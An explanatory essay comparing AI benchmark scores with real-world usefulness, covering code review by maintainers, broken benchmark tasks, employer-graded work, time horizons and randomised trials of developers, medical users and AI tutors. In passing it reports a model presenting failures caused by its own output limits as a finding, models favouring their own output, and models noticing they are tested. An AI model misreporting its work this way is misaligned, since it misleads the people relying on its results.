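The tests in unfamiliar homes support the companies' claim that varied data helps a robot work in new places. They provide little evidence about Brooks's objection, because towels, toys and duvets tolerate fairly rough handling. A robot can grip a towel much too hard, for example, without damaging it.

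Some of the other results are harder to reconcile with Brooks's argument. π0.7 uses camera images and the robot's joint positions, with no separate touch sensors, yet it can peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine. OpenAI's policy for the Rubik's cube didn't use touch sensors either. These robots still got some indirect information about force, since a joint that stops short of its target has probably met resistance. Much of π0.7's training data also came from robots rather than videos of people, so its success doesn't show that human video alone would be enough.

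Figure's own account of Helix 02 gives Brooks some support. The company credits touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms with making new tasks possible, such as picking out individual pills. In that task, the fingers hide the pill and a little too much force can ruin the attempt. Figure could test the role of touch directly by training the same model with and without the touch sensors and comparing the two versions on both pills and towels.

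## AI benchmarks checked against the standards of real users

Moving a robot into an unfamiliar home changes the room, the objects and the light all at once. Researchers who study language models can change only the standard used to judge the work. They take answers or code that a model has already produced for a benchmark and ask the people who would have to use them whether they are good enough. Because the output is the same, the benchmark score and the users' score can differ only if the standards differ or the human judges are inconsistent, and researchers can measure that inconsistency.

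### New photographs for old tests

Earlier checks kept the scoring rule and replaced the test cases. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for ImageNet by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. Their ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the drop did not come from years of tuning models to the old test, since the newest models should then have lost the most.

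In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the accuracy drop to the choice of photographs. Recht's team had matched the two sets by how often paid workers agreed that a photograph showed its label. With only a few workers per photograph, some unclear ones got in by chance, so the new set was harder than it seemed. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

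*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets with real distribution shifts, which are differences between the data a system is trained on and the data it receives in use. In one dataset, a classifier has to identify tumour tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. With standard training, accuracy was about 93% on slides from the hospitals used in training and 70% on slides from the new one. Training methods designed for distribution shifts did not reliably close such gaps.

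More varied training data has since helped more, as it did for robots in unfamiliar homes. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned from captioned pictures on the web, matched an older classifier's 76% accuracy on the original ImageNet test. Its accuracy fell by 6 points on Recht's photographs, compared with 12 for the older classifier.

### Maintainers review code that passed the tests

Software can give the right output and still be unfit to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, then writes a change to fix the problem. An automated grader runs prepared tests on the change and marks it as passed or failed. In the real projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

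In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study that replaced the grader with maintainers. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. They worked on GitHub, as they would for a real review, and nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a change.

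The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks because the code was an old version, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet, since projects normally expect a change to come with its own tests.

Nearly all the changes under review had passed the automated grader. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the grader, and checked this assumption on 31 failed changes covering 27 problems. A valid fix had failed the grader on only one of those problems.

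Maintainers sometimes disagree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To find out how much this mattered, the study mixed in 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. A model whose changes were all as good as these would therefore score 68%, and the study divides every acceptance rate by that figure:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{share of changes accepted}}{0.68}$$

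Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, passes the tests on 50 and has 17 changes accepted. Its corrected rate is 17/0.68 = 25%, 25 points below its automated score. Even by this more generous count, half of its passing changes would be refused. In the real results, the corrected acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap would have been 35 points.

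The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. A reasonable range is about 54% to 80%, which in the example would mean 21 to 31 acceptable changes out of 50. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the published margin suggests, though it seems very unlikely that noise explains all of it.

As a second measure, the maintainers estimated how close each change was to something they could merge, and they put about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there. This standard depends much less on a maintainer's taste in the final details, yet the models' scores were again roughly half of their automated scores.

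### Why the maintainers refused

Many changes were rejected for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the reported problem but broke something else. The most serious cases failed to solve the problem or contained bugs, even though they had passed the tests.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more basic faults in the changes that passed. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, but it produced working, though poorly written, fixes for many problems on which the previous model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models. Much of this progress would not show up in the acceptance rate alone.

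How to close the gap depends on these reasons. A model can probably avoid long-winded code if someone tells it the project's rules, but a bug that the tests miss will go unnoticed unless someone reads the code or writes better tests. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review.

Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises and resubmits a change after a maintainer comments on it. The study therefore can't show how many of the models' changes would have been acceptable after one round of comments. It covers three projects, and the problems were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. The newest model was released in September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 24-point gap is a poor estimate of today's.

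It is unclear whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score. But the level of acceptance was lower than the automated score in all three projects. METR adds that this gap makes the result of an earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down, slightly less surprising.

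### Faults in the tests

The maintainers' refusals show that passing tests is not always enough, and some tests are themselves wrong. OpenAI had already found that SWE-bench Verified had design faults and contamination, which happens when benchmark tasks or their solutions get into a model's training data. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

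OpenAI then audited the replacement too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one in its original code, where they could run the tests and study failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on whether it was broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

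The faults can raise or lower a score. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, such as the exact name of an internal function, so correct solutions fail. Some instructions leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

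The pass rate shows that these faults did more than lower scores. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have written incomplete solutions that the tests accepted, guessed an unstated requirement, or learned the answer from its training data. The audit does not show how much each contributed, so adding or subtracting 30 points would not correct the score.

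The benchmark has this problem because its tasks come from the history of real projects, where a contributor and a maintainer often settle the details in a long discussion. The tests that accompany the final change check that one solution, because nobody wrote them to judge other solutions to the same problem. OpenAI would prefer new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

METR's result probably holds despite the problems with SWE-bench Verified. If a model had memorised the human fix, maintainers should have accepted its change about as often as the human one, so this kind of contamination would make the gap smaller. Tests that check too little would make it larger, but detecting such tests was part of the study's purpose.

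### An employer's standard

Most office work has no tests. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research projects, and graded each result by hand against a rubric listing the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

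The models tended to meet the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues judge that the models' work on every one of these tasks would have been sent back if an employee had submitted it.

One of the failures would be hard to catch with an automatic test. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the other models' abilities. The report could still have had the right sections, working code and accurate figures, so only a reader who understood the experiment would see that its conclusion was wrong.

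*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer or competing models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on the task of analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about using a model to grade such tasks.

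A tie on an index can hide differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the scores of the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to write software. But the two models also tied on Epoch's work tasks, so the index is not always a bad guide to performance on such tasks.

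The 17-point gap in November may partly reflect chance. Hand grading limits the number of tasks, and in October they fell into just five categories, so one very poor result could lower a model's average by several points. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks and set the standard, and another employer might accept work they would return. Still, their standard is the one that matters for deciding whether Epoch's own staff can hand over a task.

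Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. Raising a score on a task from 82% to 100% could change the work much more than raising it from 40% to 82%, because only the first increase removes the need for someone to check and repair every result.

The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on paid freelance projects and scores them by whether a reasonable client would accept the finished work. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best result was still below 5% by mid-2026.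 These figures look far worse than Epoch's, but much of the difference could come from the scoring, because the index, like Figure's test in rented homes, gives no partial credit.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR is best known for a different measure, the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its basic form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is:

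$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success, and $\beta$ is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on 73% of six-hour tasks and 27% of 24-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours.

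In November 2026 METR updated this work with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

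Measurement is difficult partly because there are few very long tasks and researchers have often had to guess how long a person would need for them, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved nearly all the available tasks, so there were few failures to show where its limit lay.

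The same thing happens to any fixed benchmark as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a task's power to tell the best models apart as:

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

Task $j$ has difficulty $\theta_j$, the best models have ability $c$, and $z_j$, between 0 and 1, measures how familiar developers or models already are with the task. The function $\phi$ is highest when $\theta_j = c$. Suppose two models solve the same 90 of 100 tasks and both fail another five. Only the remaining five tasks can separate them, and a lucky guess on one could reverse their order.

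Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing worn-out tasks will get steadily more expensive, because only a few experts can write problems at the limit of what models can do. They assume this rising cost in their model rather than proving it. OpenAI's audit gives some reason for optimism, since AI agents did much of the checking that engineers would once have done. But the agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and checking a task is easier than writing a new one.

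Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's time horizons more than their trend. The reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and guessed completion times, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short.

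In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the time-horizon curve using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The basic formula treats every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human as an equal increase in difficulty. In the data, difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look the same size on the chart.

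None of these corrections deals with the difference between test tasks and ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because they are a commentator's calculation and the companies' tasks and methods differ from METR's. Even so, an error of that size would matter to anyone who used the estimates to plan how much work to delegate. Models that notice they are being tested add a further complication.

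### Mathematics

In mathematics, the gap between test results and usefulness in research is much smaller. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by Epoch AI, and has helped solve long-open problems. The gap is small largely because of how mathematicians check results.

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof, how the model was trained or how hard the proof was to find. A proof that Lean accepts during a test is therefore just as valid outside it, for example in a journal. Software tests don't give this guarantee, because they try a program on only some inputs. FrontierMath checks final answers rather than proofs, so a model can occasionally get a problem right by guessing well. Requiring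 a computer-checked proof would remove that possibility.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A careless translation could therefore turn a famous problem into an easy, unrelated one. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and a mathematician can check it without following the proof. In METR's study, by contrast, maintainers had to read the whole change.

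Mathematical benchmarks closely match real use if the user only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but many mathematicians want more than that. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

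This disagreement is older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the result was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result. The AI companies could answer that a correct proof gives mathematicians something to study, and that a machine can help to explain it. This seems right, but a score for solved problems gives nobody a reason to explain the proofs.

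Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make a similar complaint about AI evaluation in general. They collected 28 cases from fields such as education, medicine and law in which good scores did not lead to useful results. They chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection can't show how common it is. Their proposal is to measure what happens to the user:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

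Here $C$ is a set of measures of what a person can do, such as making good decisions or remembering what they have learned, and $U$ is the change that using the AI causes. The result depends on the comparison. Comparing the same people's performance with and without the AI measures immediate assistance. To measure a lasting change, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. For example, a mathematician who receives a correct but unreadable proof can rely on the theorem at once, but may be no better prepared for the next problem.

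## Randomised trials of people using AI

It is hard to measure how much AI changes what people can do, because nobody can see the same person do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Comparing the tasks that people chose to do with AI against their other tasks can be very misleading. Suppose a developer uses AI for small fixes, which take 60 minutes by hand, and does large ones alone, which take 180 minutes. If AI makes each small fix 10 minutes slower, the small fixes take 70 minutes, and AI still appears to save 110 minutes per task compared with the large ones.

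### What random assignment adds

Let $A$ be 1 for tasks with AI and 0 for tasks without it, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the times a task would take with and without AI. The apparent effect has two parts:

$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid A=1] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid A=1] - E[Y_0 \mid A=0]\big)$$

The first part is the real effect of AI on the tasks that used it, 10 extra minutes. The part in brackets is how much the two groups of tasks would have differed without AI, 60 − 180 = −120 minutes. If a coin toss decides which tasks get AI, the part in brackets is zero on average, because the toss doesn't depend on the size of the task. Random assignment also removes, on average, the bias from confounders that nobody thought to measure.

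Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the people and tasks in the trial. The organisers still decide whom to recruit, which version of the AI to provide, what the control group does instead and which outcome to measure. Changing any of these choices could change the result.

### Experienced developers in their own projects

METR ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025, when AI coding tools were much weaker than they are now. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks in their own project and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task.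 When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast average reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

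Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average before any correction. The developers' own forecasts suggested that the AI group had, by chance, received slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this and estimated that tasks with AI took 19% longer. Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so a small trial may still need such a correction.

The developers also had to list their tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not change what counted as a task. This matters because developers using AI can write more code without getting more done. When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Measuring productivity in lines of code could have shown a large gain from the same work.

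Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI made developers faster, by 56% in one and 21% in another. In the first, developers wrote a very basic web server, and the AI models' training data probably included many similar programs. METR's developers were working on projects they knew extremely well, which averaged over a million lines of code.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects well, while the AI was unreliable, struggled with such large projects and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The trial had only 16 developers, too few to show how much each reason contributed. Becker and colleagues note that AI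 may well speed up people who are starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code.

The confidence interval only just excludes zero, so the true slowdown may have been very small. But the whole interval is far from the 20% saving the developers believed AI gave them. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them than it is for any particular size of slowdown.

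### When developers won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these results an unreliable signal. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

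Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours by hand and 13 with AI, a saving of only 7%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it covers only the tasks that the developer was willing to do by hand.

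Other tasks dropped out after random assignment, which is more serious because it can make the comparison unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were mostly long, the average time without AI would be too short, and AI would again seem less useful than it is.

The developers withheld tasks because of their own beliefs about AI, which had been badly wrong in the first trial. Still, their predictions were probably informative about which tasks AI would help with most, even if they exaggerated the amount. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large saving. METR considers its own estimate likely to be a lower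 bound, which seems right, though nobody can tell from these data how far below the true figure it is.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they had difficulty reporting how long a task had taken. Others had begun to choose different work. In May 2026, METR distinguished between the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the increase in the value of someone's work. For example, if AI lets a developer build a chart in one hour that would take ten hours by hand, that is a tenfold speed-up, but the developer gains nothing if the chart is worth only an hour of their time. In a METR survey that month, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate of 1.4 to 2 times for the change in the value of their work. Given the results of the first trial, such self-reports are weak evidence of the size of the gain.

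### One task and two models

METR's next design avoided asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, every participant had the same task of making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times faster.

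Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and the amount of active human time was fixed in advance, but METR gave up much of the realism of its earlier trials to achieve this. The participants weren't working on projects they had known for years. They were scored on the script's running time, which doesn't measure whether maintainers would accept the code. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers had refused many changes that passed every test. Because everyone had AI, the pilot also can't show how much faster people work with either model than by hand. A better model can probably show an advantage more easily on a single task that a computer can score than on most other work.

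The ratio of 1.8 also gives little information about how much the scripts differed. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had reduced the running time to 50 minutes after four hours of work and to 49 minutes after eight. A Fable 5 group that reached 49 minutes after 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times faster, although its script's running time would be only about a minute shorter at that point.

A study of ordinary software work made the opposite choice and kept the realism without random assignment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a US export-control directive that left all customers without Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The strongest model still available to them scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The study compares the merge rate, which is the share of proposed changes that projects accept, before and during the suspension.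 It then subtracts the change over the same period among developers who had never used Fable 5:

$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{during}} - M_{\text{before}})_{\text{users}} - (M_{\text{during}} - M_{\text{before}})_{\text{non-users}}$$

If users' merge rate $M$ fell from 80% to 76% and non-users' fell from 70% to 67%, the estimated effect of losing the model would be −1 percentage point. This estimate is valid only if both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount had users kept the model. Random assignment would have made that assumption much more plausible.

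The study's conclusion, stated in its title, does not contradict METR's pilot, because merge rate and working speed are different outcomes. Developers who lost Fable 5 could have kept their merge rate steady by working more slowly or attempting easier changes.

### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran the trial that Raman and colleagues later broke down into steps. The participants were 1,298 people in the UK who, unlike software developers working on code, were laypeople in the subject. They read descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history, based on ten common conditions. Each person had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

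The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

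| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 95% | 56% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 61% | 57% |
| Person using a model | Under 35% | Under 45% |
| Person using their usual methods | About 47% | Similar to people using a model |

The 47% comes from the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the people using models. Only the comparison between the last two rows is randomised. It shows that using these models made people worse at naming relevant conditions than using their usual methods, and no better at choosing what to do.

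Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 people had left out important details in their first message. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the full description.

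Information was also lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of those were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

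The scoring rule makes part of this loss look larger than it was. An answer counted as correct if it included any one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists did better. Someone who copied every condition the model mentioned would have scored roughly 70% without knowing which ones mattered. The level of care is a better measure of whether the advice was useful, and the gap between the models alone and the people using them was much smaller on that measure.

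The usual substitutes for testing on people, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored under 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores on the same cases. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, whereas real people varied much more.

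The trial was itself a simplified setting. The participants were reading about symptoms instead of feeling them, so they couldn't check whether a pain was getting worse, and they had no reason to be frightened. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A newer model that asks good follow-up questions might get much of the information that people leave out. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users, and finding out would take another trial with people.

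### Trials of AI tutors

Schools are a useful comparison because teachers can organise how students use the AI. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and the organisation Fab AI report a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. They asked the teachers of 24 classes to use a Gemini tutor in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the other 24 classes continued as usual. Being in a class with the tutor raised test scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

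This result is less precise than the number of students suggests. Students in the same class share a teacher and a room, so the trial has at most 48 independent units, one per class. The classes came from only 12 schools (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*), so even they may not be fully independent. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* (2026) also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That implies typical progress of about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the gain sounds enormous partly because typical progress is slow.

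*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students who were behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Their daily remedial sessions used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The paper reports a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. The tutor may therefore have added very little.

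| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| How students used the tutor | In lessons led by their teacher | By choosing to ask it for help |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions |
| Outcome | Mathematics test | Mathematics test |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 |

How much students used the tutor could explain much of the difference between the two trials. In Sierra Leone, the average student spent 15 hours with it, according to Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*, although the researchers had asked for only 12. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that "engagement was thin" (quoted in LA School Report). Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

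The Tennessee trial also estimated the gain from a full year of active participation at 0.14 standard deviations, roughly double the average effect of being assigned to the programme. Such estimates usually assume that assignment makes no difference to students who don't take part. The smaller figure is more useful for deciding whether to buy the software, because a school can't guarantee that students will use the tutor it gives them.

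AI tutoring worked well in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the lessons, and did little in Tennessee, where use was optional. Teacher leadership could explain the gap, but so could differences in the country, the students' earlier attainment, the software, the length of the programme or the comparison group. Two results are too few to separate these explanations. Random assignment removed confounding within each trial, but not from a comparison between them.

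A trial can also test human involvement along with the AI. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 students in five UK schools, expert tutors supervised the AI and could revise its messages. A good result would not show what happens when a school uses the same AI without them.

Researchers can test the effect of support by giving schools the same software and varying only the help that comes with it. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal did this with Khan Academy in 83 government boarding schools in India (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). All the schools had the software, and the ones with more structured support made much larger gains. A similar trial of AI tutors would give every class the same tutor and randomly choose which teachers build it into their lessons.

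## Driverless cars and working robots in service

Randomised trials of AI usually last weeks or months, and the organisers decide who takes part. A machine in regular service has to handle whatever situations arise, for years. Driverless cars have the longest record of moving from research into regular service, about three decades, and their developers had to deal one by one with real-world conditions that earlier research had left out.

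### From automated steering to paid rides

In the summer of 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University traveled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,849 miles. A program found the lane in camera images and turned the wheel. The two researchers worked the accelerator and brakes, and they steered for the other 50 miles or so. Because they couldn't predict when they would need to steer, one of them had to watch the road the whole way. Most of the route was freeway, which has no pedestrians or crossroads.

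DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles on courses closed to ordinary traffic. In its first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, vehicles had to follow a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert on their own. The best one got just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. In both races, DARPA gave each team a list of GPS positions to follow. The vehicles had to find a drivable path between those positions, but they didn't have to predict what another driver would do.

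DARPA's Urban Challenge of November 2007 added other traffic. Vehicles drove about 60 miles around a disused air force base in California, obeying the state's traffic rules among other robots and cars with professional drivers. Six of the eleven finalists finished. The course still had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and DARPA's staff could stop any vehicle by radio.

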